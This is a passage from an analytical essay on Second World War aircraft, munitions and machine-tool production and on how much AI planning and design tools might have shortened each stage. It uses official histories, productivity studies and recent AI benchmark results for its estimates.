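It is hard to tell how much output Britain lost to changes on the line, because British and American factories differed in other ways. In 1944 Britain needed 21 workers for each plane it made in a year, against 11 in the United States. But American assembly plants averaged nearly 60 planes a week and British ones about ten, and hours per plane fall as the rate of production rises. When Mensforth adjusted for this, the British figure dropped to 12, and the two countries produced almost the same weight of airframe per worker. So changes on the line probably reduced British output much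 less than small factories did, although the adjustment is too rough to rule out a loss of about 10 percent from the changes.

The American system had its own advantage in 1942 and 1943, when the armed forces needed planes immediately. *The Production Record* concludes that moving the modifications onto the production line before 1944 would have caused unacceptable delays. The Army Air Forces began moving them there in the summer of 1944, once output was secure.

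AI could make this choice easier. Each design change means redrawing the parts, redesigning the tools, rescheduling the suppliers and then remaking the tools, and AI could greatly speed up every step except the last. Computer-controlled machine tools would reduce the work of remaking tools, since many changes to a part need only a new program. But an AI in 1941 could not have known exactly what changes crews would ask for after two years of fighting.

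### Mental work and physical time

The steps divide fairly clearly once the work on paper is separated from the work on metal.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take physical time |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings and stress calculations | Almost all of it | Tests to supply missing data |
| Tool design and process planning | Almost all of it | Cutting, fitting and proving the tools |
| Machine programming | Almost all of it | Trial cuts and inspection |
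| Wind-tunnel and material tests | Choosing tests, analyzing results | Making models and samples, running the tests |
| Prototype | Parts lists and instructions | Making and assembling parts |
| Flight tests | Planning flights, diagnosing faults | Flying, repairs and waiting for parts |

Simulation can move some work out of the right-hand column, because a good simulation lets engineers reject weak designs before building them, which leaves fewer to test. Engineers already use computers to model airflow, stress and heat, so a country in the 2030s would start with part of this gain. Simulation works best when engineers understand the physics well and have measured the materials. It is much less useful for finding manufacturing defects or problems that nobody thought to include in the model.

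The B-29's engines had defects of this kind and repeatedly failed or caught fire during test flights in late 1942. On February 18, 1943, a fire spread to the wing of the second prototype, which crashed into a Seattle meat-packing plant, killing the test pilot Edmund Allen, his crew and 20 people on the ground. Investigators found defective engines and poor quality control at the manufacturer.

Production went ahead anyway. In January 1944 only 16 of the 97 B-29s off the production line were serviceable. General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, visited the Kansas bases that March and found that parts were missing and nobody could locate them. Contractors had to drop other work to supply them, and about 150 planes left for Asia by the end of April. According to *The Production Record*, the B-29 in effect had its service testing in combat.

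Its engines continued to fail there. Of 29 crashes by May 1944, investigators blamed 14 directly on the engines and related systems. Ortensie reports that engineers traced many of the failures to flaws in the valve metal from fabrication. Others came from loose valve seats, which the engineers attributed to pressure on the contractor to deliver. A simulation of a perfectly made engine would have missed both faults. It might have been better at predicting problems caused by India's heat, which contributed to five crashes near Karachi in two days.

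More testing in 1943 might have saved lives and months of repairs, but it would also have delayed the first usable planes, so it isn't clear that waiting would have been better. Faster diagnosis would have helped either way. An AI that compared reports from every engine might have found the pattern in the valve failures sooner, if mechanics had recorded the failures properly.

Building more prototypes can also shorten testing. Better engineers can't make a 200-hour engine test any shorter, but ten engines can run at once. British firms eventually began to build several prototypes of each type, followed closely by a batch of pre-production planes, so that pilots could do more flying in a short time.

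### How reliable is AI at this kind of work?

Whether AI could take over the mental work depends heavily on how often people would have to correct it. One indication is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

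That is very fast progress for 13 months. But the best model's work still fell short of the professional's on more than half of the projects, and freelance jobs take far fewer hours than the hundreds of thousands that go into an aircraft design.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on first attempts and to prefer their own output to better human work. These habits would be dangerous in a design office, where engineers expect to discard first attempts and need to recognize when someone else's design is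 better.

Neither test measures mechanical or electrical engineering directly, and the error rate for a single drawing is hard to infer from a score on whole projects. Even if only one drawing in 100 were wrong, a plane with 10,000 specially tooled parts would have 100 bad ones, and any of them might stop the assembly line. Software can easily catch two parts that occupy the same space, but it is less likely to catch a bolt that no worker can reach. Still, AI would only have to make fewer mistakes than wartime drawing offices, which made plenty. Mensforth blamed poor manufacturing information for many of the troubles in reaching large-scale production.

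### How many months could AI save?

The table uses Amdahl's law to make a rough estimate of how much time AI could save on a new aircraft that would otherwise take 48 months, about the minimum for a British wartime heavy bomber. It assumes that the steps happen one after another. In the last column, people checking the AI's work take a quarter of the time that the mental tasks originally took, which limits the speedup on those tasks to four times.

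| Mental share of the 48 months | Months if AI does it 10 times faster | Months if checking limits the speedup to 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35 | 37 |
| 50% | 26 | 30 |
| 70% | 18 | 23 |

Nobody measured the true share. Tests and trials took about 30 percent of the peacetime timetable, and building prototypes and tools took a good deal more, so 70 percent looks too high. A reasonable guess is half, which would cut four years to a little over two. Better simulation could reduce the total further by replacing some of the tests. With current models the saving would probably be smaller, because engineers would have to check much of the work.

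A factory that already had its building and workers would also benefit. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives 28 months as the average time to switch an operating plant to a different type of plane and reach full production. Plants usually kept making the old type during the preparations, so they lost less output than that figure suggests. If half of the 28 months was planning, and AI did it ten times faster, the switch would take about 15 months. Nearly all of that time would be spent making the new tools, installing them and getting them to work.

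## Was poor coordination the real limit, and could AI planners have done better?

A plant with finished drawings and good tools still needed metal, and in 1942 the metal often failed to arrive. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history from 1946, dozens and perhaps hundreds of American production lines shut down briefly that summer and fall because they ran out of materials. Metal was scarce, and some of it was in the wrong place. Some shipyards held steel they couldn't use for another 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines. Many historians credit central planning with ending this confusion in 1943. If they are right, a better planner might have ended it sooner.

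### Priority ratings

The government began by rating each contract with a letter from A to C and a number from 1 to 10 (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, *The Paradox of Planning*, 1996). A manufacturer had to complete A-1 orders before A-2 orders, and so on down the scale.

Officials soon gave A-1 to almost everything, since nobody could then blame them for a late delivery. Prime contractors, who dealt directly with the government, could also rate the orders they placed with subcontractors, and tended to choose A-1 too. Once most orders had the top rating, a steel mill could no longer use it to decide which to fill first. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, and later added higher ones, up to AAA. The ratings stabilized only when raw materials became plentiful.

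A top priority rating works if few projects have it. In the winter of 1943–44, British firms had five or six months to build most of the Mulberry harbours, the prefabricated ports that the Allies towed to Normandy. *From Pearl Harbor to Victory in Europe*, a chapter of the British official history, reports that the Ministry of Supply spread work on the pier-heads among 300 firms and on the floating roadways among 250. The ministry met the deadline by giving the work overriding priority, which it sometimes used ruthlessly. At one point the piers took up half of Britain's output of military bridging, so the ministry could hardly have given many projects the same priority.

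In 1942 the War Production Board tried a more ambitious system, the Production Requirements Plan. Every manufacturer was to report its contracts and stocks, and the Board would decide how much material each could buy. The Board had too few people to process the reports and too little time to organize them, and some of its officials opposed the plan.

### The feasibility dispute

The armed forces were ordering more than the country could make, a larger problem that better ratings couldn't have fixed. In January 1942 Roosevelt called for 185,000 planes and 120,000 tanks within two years. That month the Board added up the services' programs for 1942 and got a total of about $60 billion. Its economists thought the country could produce about $40 billion.

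Robert Nathan, the economist who chaired the Board's planning committee, presented that estimate at the committee's first meeting on February 20, according to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946). He and his colleagues had compared the program with expected national income, raw materials and labor. Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive who ran the Board, decided to aim above the estimate.

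In October Simon Kuznets, an economist on the committee's staff, put the feasible total for 1943 at $75 billion. The official objective, including work left over from 1942, was $97 billion. If planes, merchant ships and aid to allies were exempt from cuts, they would use $49 billion of the $75 billion. That would leave $26 billion for everything else, about half of what the services wanted for it.

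The Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book on the dispute, names General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, as one of the economists' main opponents. Somervell conceded that the 1942 program would probably finish three months late, but he objected that cutting the objectives would mean recalculating the Army's whole supply program.

Kuznets suggested keeping the objectives and allowing more time to meet them, which he thought would arouse less opposition and work just as well. On October 13 the Board resolved that the program was impossible, and Nelson then asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff which deliveries could wait until 1944. According to HistoryNet, the military accepted that its objectives shouldn't be far above the likely maximum output, and Nelson agreed to a new plan for allocating metal in which officers would take part. In November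 the Army cut its 1942 program to $31 billion, half the figure it had set in February and roughly what industry delivered.

The economists' first estimate, made without a computer, was nearly right. Actual output in 1942 exceeded their ceiling by only about 10 percent. The Board still took almost eight months to act on the problem. AI could have answered Somervell's objection by recalculating the Army's program overnight, but he would still have had to accept a smaller program.

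### The Controlled Materials Plan

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, took charge of materials at the Board in September 1942. Behind locked doors, he brought together British advisers and the people who had drawn up several rival schemes, and they produced the Controlled Materials Plan. It rationed steel, copper and aluminum in the following steps.

1. Each claimant agency, such as the Army, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, told the Board how much metal its program needed.
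2. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency cut its program to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors. Each share had a number identifying the program and the month.
4. The contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest to their subcontractors.
5. Firms quoted the allotment number when they ordered metal. The mills filled those orders and reported their shipments to the Board.

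Cheating was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Makers of common parts who sold to many customers could apply directly to the Board.

Suppose the Navy asks for 1,000,000 tons of steel for one quarter. The Board allots it 850,000 tons, or 85 percent, which is the share of their carbon steel requests that the agencies together received for the last quarter of 1943. The Navy gives 40,000 tons to a shipyard, which needs engines from one supplier, who in turn needs shafts from another. (The tonnages are invented.)

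| Firm | Receives, tons | Passes on, tons | Orders from mills, tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipyard | 40,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Engine builder | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Shaft maker | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

Together the three firms order exactly 40,000 tons. A contractor could put an A-1 rating on as many orders as it liked, but once it had passed a ton of steel to a supplier, it could no longer use that ton itself.

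The plan also left Washington fewer decisions than the Production Requirements Plan had. Agencies and contractors now chose how much each factory got, and the Board rationed three metals instead of a long list of materials. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore see the plan as a retreat from detailed central planning.

### How much did the plan achieve?

Eliot Janeway, who wrote the most influential history of the mobilization, thought the plan had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower." Annual figures seem to support this, since munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943 by the Board's count. The historian Alan Milward suggested that without the plan there would have been too little steel for landing craft.

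The monthly figures are much less favorable to the plan. It began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. Copper production had peaked in June, and aluminum followed in October. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested each type of munitions for changes in its output trend. For most types, growth sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943 or later. Only ammunition sped up in between, in February 1943, before the plan had started.

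Agencies also left part of their allotments unused, issuing only 93 percent of their carbon steel to contractors in the third quarter of 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff infer that metal was no longer very scarce, because agencies wouldn't usually leave valuable allotments unused. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour rose about 12 percent between the month the plan became compulsory and its next peak. The plan could have added at most that much there, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute much of the rise to long production runs.

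They compare the mobilization to the California gold rush. The government offered good prices and paid for factories, so firms rushed in and produced weapons once the plants were ready. The aluminum company Alcoa, for example, tripled its output between 1941 and 1943 after federal contracts had removed most of the risk of expanding.

The dates are strong evidence that the plan did not cause the surge. They are weaker evidence about the effect of coordination in general, because the Army had cut its program eight months before the plan became compulsory. Metal may have been easier to get in mid-1943 partly because the armed forces had stopped ordering so far beyond the country's capacity. The munitions index also doesn't measure whether factories were making the right things, since a tank that sat in storage for two years counted as much as one that went straight into battle.

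### Speer's armaments miracle

Germany seems to offer the best evidence that management alone can transform output. Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942, and by July 1944 his ministry's index of arms production had more than tripled. By one rough estimate, the number of arms workers in Germany had grown only 30 percent, so output per worker would have more than doubled. Historians have credited Speer with reducing the number of models, limiting design changes, making firms share their methods and setting fixed prices in place of cost-plus contracts, under which firms that spent more earned more.

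*Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) found several problems with the index. Speer's staff chose two weak months at the start of 1942 as its base. They also counted weapons made in occupied countries and old aircraft that had only been repaired. To see what happened inside firms, Budraß and colleagues used annual audits and company files from seven aircraft makers that together made up about half of the industry.

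| | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in value added per manual worker | 17.3% | 17.3% | 9.2% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 3.7% |

These rates amount to a gain of about 59 percent in the four years before Speer took office and 7 percent in the two years after. The Air Ministry introduced fixed prices in 1937 and in 1938 told firms to concentrate on a few types, above all the Ju 88 bomber. Three of the firms needed an average of 100,000 hours to build a Ju 88 in October 1939 and about 15,000 in August 1941.

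The firms also had far more equipment and workers. Before 1941 their fixed assets grew by an average of 18 percent a year and their manual workforce by 24.5 percent, and both kept growing afterward. Much of the later labor was forced. By March 1944 concentration camp prisoners made up more than half of the manual workers at Heinkel's Oranienburg plant. In a later article, *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing*, Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2010) also name outsourcing as a major source of the productivity gains.

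Aircraft made up about 40 percent of German arms production, and Budraß and colleagues warn that other industries may have been different. But the Air Ministry kept aircraft production largely outside Speer's control until March 1944, and aircraft output still followed much the same path as total arms output. That is hard to explain if his reforms were the main cause.

Management mattered, since fixed prices and long production runs were management decisions. But firms took years to get the full benefit of these decisions, whereas a bad decision could do damage within months. In mid-1943 the Air Ministry told the aircraft maker Henschel to switch from the Ju 88 to a new heavy fighter. It withdrew the order when the changeover was almost complete, and Henschel then had to spend time restoring Ju 88 production while Germany was desperate for planes.

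### What AI could have calculated

AI would have helped most where the Board lacked clerks and up-to-date information. Even the unsuccessful Production Requirements Plan revealed large excess stocks. An AI planner could have read every firm's report as it came in, worked out how much metal each weapon needed each month, and found the shipyards with 18 months of steel to spare.

AI planning would have been especially useful for timing. Nathan's committee found that factories were ahead of schedule on the easy items and behind on the difficult ones that had to go with them. Annual totals also made supplies look better than they were, because much of the new metal would arrive late in the year. Kuznets had asked for only a quarterly review, but recalculating the whole program every week would have exposed such problems early.

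AI could also have shortened the eight months between the announcement of the Controlled Materials Plan and its full operation. Eberstadt's papers on the plan deal almost entirely with finding staff, because few people who understood materials control were willing to move to Washington.

An AI planner would still have depended on what firms reported. One of the Board's inventory forms covered raw materials but left out half-finished goods, and firms rarely sent in current figures. A planner in the 2030s could use electronic records, though it would need access to those of thousands of small suppliers.

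Nobody has measured how much the stoppages of 1942 reduced output. Suppose better allocation had raised that year's munitions output by 12 percent, the upper limit that Landon-Lane and Rockoff give for the plan's effect on shipyard productivity. The gain would have been $3.8 billion, or about three and a half weeks of production at the 1943 rate. This is only a rough estimate, because it applies one industry's figure to the whole economy. Completing escort vessels before tanks that nobody could yet ship might have mattered more than the extra output.

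### What it could not have settled

Two programs can each have a perfect schedule and still need the same valves. A 1943 article from the U.S. Naval Institute gives the example of destroyer escorts and synthetic rubber plants, whose orders could go to the same manufacturer. Time's *business struggle for power* describes this conflict, in which the official in charge of rubber finally had to accept 43.6 percent of what he wanted. AI could have estimated how many fewer ships or tires each choice would produce, but someone with authority would still have had to choose.

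Roosevelt had avoided giving anyone that authority, insisting in 1940 that he needed no "Poobah, Czar, or Akoond of Swat." For part of 1941, Nelson gave orders to William Knudsen's agency, while Knudsen sat on the board that gave orders to Nelson. In February 1943, Nelson fired Eberstadt before Eberstadt's plan had started. By one account, Roosevelt had been hours away from offering Nelson's job to someone else.

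Some conflicts over authority began with staff shortages. In 1942 Nelson let the Army and Navy place contracts without the Board's approval, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff suspect he had little choice because he didn't have enough people to check them. Nelson later complained that by the time requests for metal reached the Board, the services had already signed the contracts and manufacturers were looking for supplies. With AI to review the contracts, he might have kept the power to approve them.

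The people who supplied the Board's information also had reasons to mislead it. Agencies expected cuts, so they asked for more than they needed. Some supply officers tried to finish goods in 1942 that would have waited two years for shipment. The office that allocated aluminum to aircraft plants overstated its needs and, for two quarters, kept what amounted to a double set of books.

AI could have caught some of this by comparing each request with the metal that actually went into a plane. But the agencies could also have used AI to write more convincing requests. Better auditing wouldn't have removed the motive either. Budraß and colleagues suspect that the German firm Junkers held back some cost savings until after the next price review, when it could keep more of the profit.

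Production plans also changed as the war changed. The American aircraft program went through 16 schedules between January 1942 and July 1945. In Britain, the Allied command approved the Mulberry harbours only in August 1943, and later enlarged them to land two more divisions. AI could have helped firms respond to these decisions quickly, but it couldn't have made commanders decide sooner.

The longest delays were political. In 1939 an advisory board of businessmen recommended that a single powerful agency run any mobilization. It also concluded that the country had enough steel and aluminum capacity, a mistake that a better forecast might have prevented. Roosevelt dissolved the board that November and kept its report from the public until after the war. He had plenty of plans available, because the War Department had kept an office for planning industrial mobilization since 1921, as Gropman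 describes.

### AI planning in today's shipyards

The US Navy has begun using AI for some of this work. In December 2025 it announced a $448 million investment in Ship OS, which uses software from the data company Palantir to combine information from shipyards and suppliers. The Navy reported that in a trial at the submarine builder General Dynamics Electric Boat, schedule planning time fell from 160 hours to under 10 minutes. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, material reviews that had taken weeks took less than an hour.

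That makes scheduling almost 1,000 times faster, but 160 hours is only four weeks' work for one person, and a submarine takes years to build. The benefit would be larger if managers could redo the schedule whenever a part was late and keep people working on something else. To measure that, the Navy would need to compare delivery dates or hours of idle labor, and the trial figures include neither.

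Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities, though they expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly. The feasibility dispute fits their argument, because the economists had a good estimate months before the government acted on it. But organizations can change quickly when they are frightened enough. Production of most types of munitions began to accelerate within weeks of Pearl Harbor, though many of the factories responsible had been under construction since 1940 or 1941.

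## How long did factories and machine tools take, and could AI shorten that?

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the government had been authorizing new combat aircraft plants for a year and a half, but none of them had produced a plane. None reached full production before 1943, so production in the first year of the war depended on older plants with new extensions. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* reports that a new assembly plant took an average of 31 months from the start of construction to full operation, including 18 months before it produced an acceptable plane. A new engine plant took an average of 23 months, although experts had expected engine plants to take longer than assembly plants. Extending a working plant and bringing it up to its new production schedule took 21 months.

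Machinery and equipment took about 61 percent of the money spent on aircraft facilities under the Army Air Forces, and construction took 35 percent. The trade magazine American Machinist reported that its former publisher, Mason Britton, who worked out the priority system for machine tools, found that officials wanted new plants but generally didn't realize the buildings would be worthless without tools.

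### From farmland to full output

Chrysler's tank arsenal near Detroit opened much faster than the average aircraft plant. According to *Enough and On Time* (Bos and Talbot 2001), the Army and Chrysler signed the contract on August 15, 1940, and site work began on September 11. Workers started moving in heavy machinery in late January 1941, before the last wall was up, and a steam locomotive heated the building for several weeks. The arsenal presented its first tanks on April 24. Its best month was December 1942, when it delivered 907 tanks.

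| Interval at the Detroit arsenal | Months |
|---|---|
| Contract to first groundwork | 1 |
| Groundwork to first machinery | 4½ |
| First machinery to first tank | 3 |
| First tank to record month | 20 |

The arsenal spent 20 months increasing its output, far longer than it had spent preparing to open. It shipped its 500th tank in early December 1941, having averaged fewer than 70 a month, and its 2,000th the following April, having averaged more than 300 a month since December. Some of that time went on learning, but the Army also raised its quotas after Pearl Harbor. Builders began a second assembly bay in March 1942, and the hourly workforce grew from 230 to almost 5,400. The plant also switched to a new tank, the M4 Sherman, in July 1942 without stopping production.

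An AI that designed the plant and the tank in a day would have brought the first delivery forward by less than the design time it saved, because design overlapped with construction. Chrysler's engineers planned the layout, which needed more than 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 jigs and fixtures, while builders put up the steel. In the same months, a joint team with the Army was developing the M3 tank, because the model Chrysler had first agreed to make was already obsolete. Even with perfect drawings in September, Chrysler could not have installed the machine tools until the plant had a floor.

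Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run took about 21 months from the government's decision to the first complete B-24. In the spring of 1941 the government enlarged the plan to 200 complete planes a month, plus 150 sets of parts for other plants to assemble. Ford averaged only about 80 complete planes a month from its first delivery to the end of 1943, then about 300 a month over the next year and a half.

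Four other bomber plants, at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha, had similar trouble. The companies signed construction contracts in February and March 1941. In December 1942 General Arnold told his staff that all four were running at 20 percent of capacity or less, and they were not due to reach full operation until late 1943. The official history attributes such delays to poor management and shortages of materials and labor, among other difficulties, rather than to a lack of floor space. AI might have supplied better management, so the slow rise in output after the plants opened looks like a better target for it than construction.

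### The queue for machine tools

Nearly every war plant needed machine tools, and few firms could make them. Time's *Bottlenecks*, from the fall of 1939, described toolmaking as slow, artisan-like work that could take up to two years for a specialized machine. Most makers were small family firms without much capital. According to *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), about 200 small companies, averaging fewer than 100 employees, made most of the machine tools that industry used in 1940. Many owners didn't want to expand, because they feared bankruptcy once the orders stopped. Those who did want to expand needed more lathes and milling machines, the same machines their customers were waiting for.

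The industry still grew very quickly. Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* gives deliveries for 1939 and 1941. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* gives output for 1940 to 1942, and its 1941 figure is lower than the first article's. The 1940 backlog comes from Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*.

| Year | Machine tools, $ million | Backlog at or near year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 200 | – |
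| 1940 | 450 | About a year's work |
| 1941 | 775 or 840 | – |
| 1942 | 1,500 (expected) | About nine months' work |

Between 1939 and 1941 the toolmakers' workforce grew from 43,000 to 110,000 while deliveries more than quadrupled, so deliveries per worker rose by about 64 percent. Longer hours and higher prices probably account for some of this increase, but it suggests that a craft industry could get more from each worker when it had to.

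It still wasn't enough. By Pearl Harbor the toolmakers were delivering $100 million of machines a month, and early in 1942 the War Production Board asked for $166 million. That December the Board announced that more than $1 billion of orders were unfilled and would take nine months to complete, as Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942), a New Zealand newspaper report, relates. A simple formula describes the wait:

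months to clear the backlog = unfilled orders / monthly output

The Board's figures imply output of a little over $110 million a month. (The same announcement put production at 15 times the 1939 level, which doesn't fit these figures.) If AI had helped the toolmakers raise output by half, the same orders would have taken six months to fill. Better scheduling alone could only have moved some customers forward by moving others back, so it wouldn't have shortened the queue. It might still have been worth doing, since a bomber plant missing its last ten machines needed them more than a plant that was still being built.

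Contractors made the problem worse by ordering late. Wanek reports delivery times of six to 12 months, yet firms typically ordered tools only after settling the main contract, and often when they needed them immediately. An AI could have listed the tools needed from early drawings and ordered them months sooner. But if every contractor had done this in 1940, all the orders would have joined the queue earlier and the wait would have been just as long, unless toolmakers had expanded in response.

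The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that financed war factories, began buying machine tools for a common pool before particular contractors had asked for them. Its tool orders rose from $235 million in May 1941 to a peak of $1.36 billion in 1942. The agency could have used AI forecasts to decide which machines to buy, but the money mattered more because the government took on the financial risk that could have bankrupted the toolmakers.

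It is hard to say when the shortage ended. American Machinist dates peak output to 1942, and the official Air Forces history mentions surplus tools in the same year, although the Board still had that nine-month backlog in December. Surpluses were substantial by mid-1943. Yet late that year, Chrysler's Dodge plant in Chicago had only about three-quarters of the more than 7,000 machine tools it needed to make aircraft engines. Some companies hoarded tools or used them on unimportant work, and a plant that needed a gear grinder could not use a spare drill press instead.

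Officials spent months searching the country for idle machines. An AI planner with a current inventory could have matched those machines to waiting plants in hours, but the owners would still have had to report them honestly and give them up.

The delay also held up the supply of weapons. Time magazine calculated in 1942 that most of the weapons then in use had been made six months earlier, in plants that opened in 1941 with tools ordered in late 1940. By that reckoning, tools made in 1942 would produce weapons that saw action in late 1943 or 1944. The shortage returned when the country rearmed for the Korean War. Soon after the war began, small manufacturers complained to Congress's Select Committee on Small Business that they were struggling to get defense contracts because they couldn't obtain machine tools.

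### Converting the car industry

The car industry already owned a huge stock of machine tools, so using them looked like a way to avoid waiting for new ones. The car companies said 10 or 15 percent of their tools could make munitions, while toolmakers and union leaders said about half could. By June 1942, 66 percent of the industry's tools were being used for war work.

Undersecretary of War Robert Patterson later testified that the companies had supplied inaccurate data. Wanek finds no direct evidence that they did so on purpose, but in 1941 they had good reason to underestimate how much of their machinery could be converted. Car sales were booming, and no company wanted to convert its plants while its rivals went on selling cars. An AI could have compared each machine's size and precision with the parts a tank or engine needed, but it would have needed the companies' own records, and the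 companies benefited from a low estimate.

Car factories could switch fairly easily to trucks and jeeps, and could make components for larger weapons. Engineers and managers who understood mass production were useful almost anywhere. The buildings were a bigger problem. Air Corps officers thought car factories lacked the space and clearance for assembling aircraft, and tanks required stronger buildings and a different layout. Many machines were also too specialized to reuse. Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines. As of October 1941, carmakers planned to do 62 percent of their defense work in new plants and 38 percent in converted ones.

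Converting an existing factory was usually quicker than building a new one, but for aircraft engines it made almost no difference. Converting a car-engine factory to full production of aircraft engines took about as long as the 23 months needed for a new plant, because both needed special machinery, which took about as long to make as a new building took to put up.

Some conversions went much faster. The government stopped passenger car production after January 31, 1942, and by June the industry had finished most of its changeover. Those five months understate the time it took, since carmakers already had a $4 billion munitions program at the time of Pearl Harbor and many of the new plants were well under way. Some smaller firms switched to very different products. *Converting Industry*, a 1942 government radio script, mentions one plant that went from orange squeezers to gauges and another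 from hair curlers to clamps for aircraft.

Practice before the war also helped. From 1938, Congress let the armed forces place "educational orders," small contracts that taught a company to make a weapon and tested its methods. Winchester estimated that one such order let it begin full production of the M1 rifle a year earlier. AI could do part of this preparation without a contract by working out the tools and steps for thousands of products in advance, but companies found out whether their methods worked by doing a trial run.

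A planner could have done little about the decision to keep making cars. In January 1941 federal officials ruled out any cut in car production for the first half of the year. They later announced a cut for August, and the industry used the intervening months to stockpile steel and build cars at a record pace. William Knudsen, the former General Motors president who was then running defense production, worried that a sharper cut would put people out of work before there were enough defense orders to employ them. He may have been right, but the delay used up metal and machine time that the country wanted a year later.

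### Running the machines for longer

A factory short of machines can also run the ones it has for more hours. In 1939 most American aircraft plants worked little more than one shift.

| Schedule | Machine hours a week | Multiple of one shift |
|---|---|---|
| One eight-hour shift, five days | 40 | 1 |
| Three shifts, five days | 120 | 3 |
| Three shifts, seven days | 168 | 4.2 |

The Detroit arsenal was running around the clock, seven days a week, by the fall of 1942. Most plants did less, and few aircraft companies ever ran at full capacity. In May 1942, Lockheed, Boeing and North American had some plants on three shifts but only five days a week, which left the machines idle for 48 hours a week.

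More labor can make up for missing equipment mainly through extra shifts. A plant with 100 lathes and enough machinists for one shift gets 4,000 hours of lathe work a week. With enough machinists for three shifts, it gets 12,000 hours, the same as if it had bought another 200 lathes, which in 1941 might have taken up to a year to arrive. More skilled workers would therefore have partly relieved the shortage of machines.

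This was especially true of the toolmakers. In May 1941 Knudsen prepared an appeal for them to go immediately to three shifts, seven days a week, according to the newspaper story *Army may send skilled men back to work* (1941). He and his colleague Sidney Hillman also wanted draft boards to stop taking craftsmen whom industry needed. If AI instructions had let beginners staff a night shift under a few experienced machinists, the extra tools would have shortened the wait for every other industry. Toolmaking was probably the best place to use an AI adviser in 1941, although a beginner would find it much harder to build a precision grinder than to rivet a wing.

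Longer hours raise output only until something else limits production. In the fall of 1939 several American brass mills went to three shifts for the first time since the First World War, but their old-fashioned foundries held them back. Machines also need maintenance, and they wear out faster when they run nonstop. A country in the 2030s could gain a lot from extra shifts at machine shops that close at five o'clock, but less in industries such as steel and chips, whose plants already run day and night. With AI-directed labor, the machine shops would still have to find people willing to work nights, but under full automation robots could work those shifts if enough of them existed.

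### How fast can a factory go up now?

Modern factories don't necessarily open faster than wartime ones. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that new robot factories in China could begin production in six to nine months if cost doesn't matter, though ten to twelve months is more usual there. In most Western countries, it estimates two years or more. Refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Ford's three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, for example, took eight to ten months to switch from gasoline to electric vehicles.

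Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière treat it as one of the better guides because building a car resembles building a humanoid robot. In the United States, the Detroit arsenal went from groundwork to its first tank in about seven and a half months, despite a winter that turned the site into a swamp. So the physical limits of construction don't explain why a Western factory takes two years. But both projects were exceptional, and neither figure includes the time needed to reach full output.

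Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the work. A hypothetical Western project that takes 24 months can illustrate what AI might change. Its main equipment arrives ten months after the order, and builders can't install it until the building is ready.

| Step | Usual months | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 5 | 3 |
| Design and equipment orders | 4 | 1 |
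| Excavation and foundations | 3 | 3 |
| Structure, power and plumbing | 5 | 4 |
| Waiting for equipment | 2 | 3 |
| Installing equipment | 2 | 2 |
| Commissioning | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 18 |

AI saves the most time on permits and design. It saves little on excavation and foundations, because concrete needs about four weeks to reach its rated strength. Better scheduling saves a month on the structure by keeping crews out of one another's way. In commissioning, when workers run the line and fix what goes wrong, AI could find faults sooner, but someone still has to make the trial parts and adjust the machines.

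The wait for equipment gets longer because the building is ready sooner but the supplier delivers no faster. If the company ordered the equipment three months earlier, before it had its permits, the wait would disappear and the factory would open after 15 months. But if the permits were refused, the company could be left with expensive presses and nowhere to put them. The War Department accepted a similar risk in August 1940, when it let aircraft companies buy tools and materials before they had signed their contracts.

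Seven weeks after Congress had provided $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. Manufacturers objected to a new limit on profits and wanted to write off their new plants against tax within five years, in case the emergency ended early. Army officers had been ready to negotiate since mid-June, but Congress didn't settle the matter until October. AI could have drafted the contracts overnight, but that wouldn't have resolved the dispute. Software can likewise prepare a permit application and check it for mistakes, but a government has to decide whether to shorten the time for objections.

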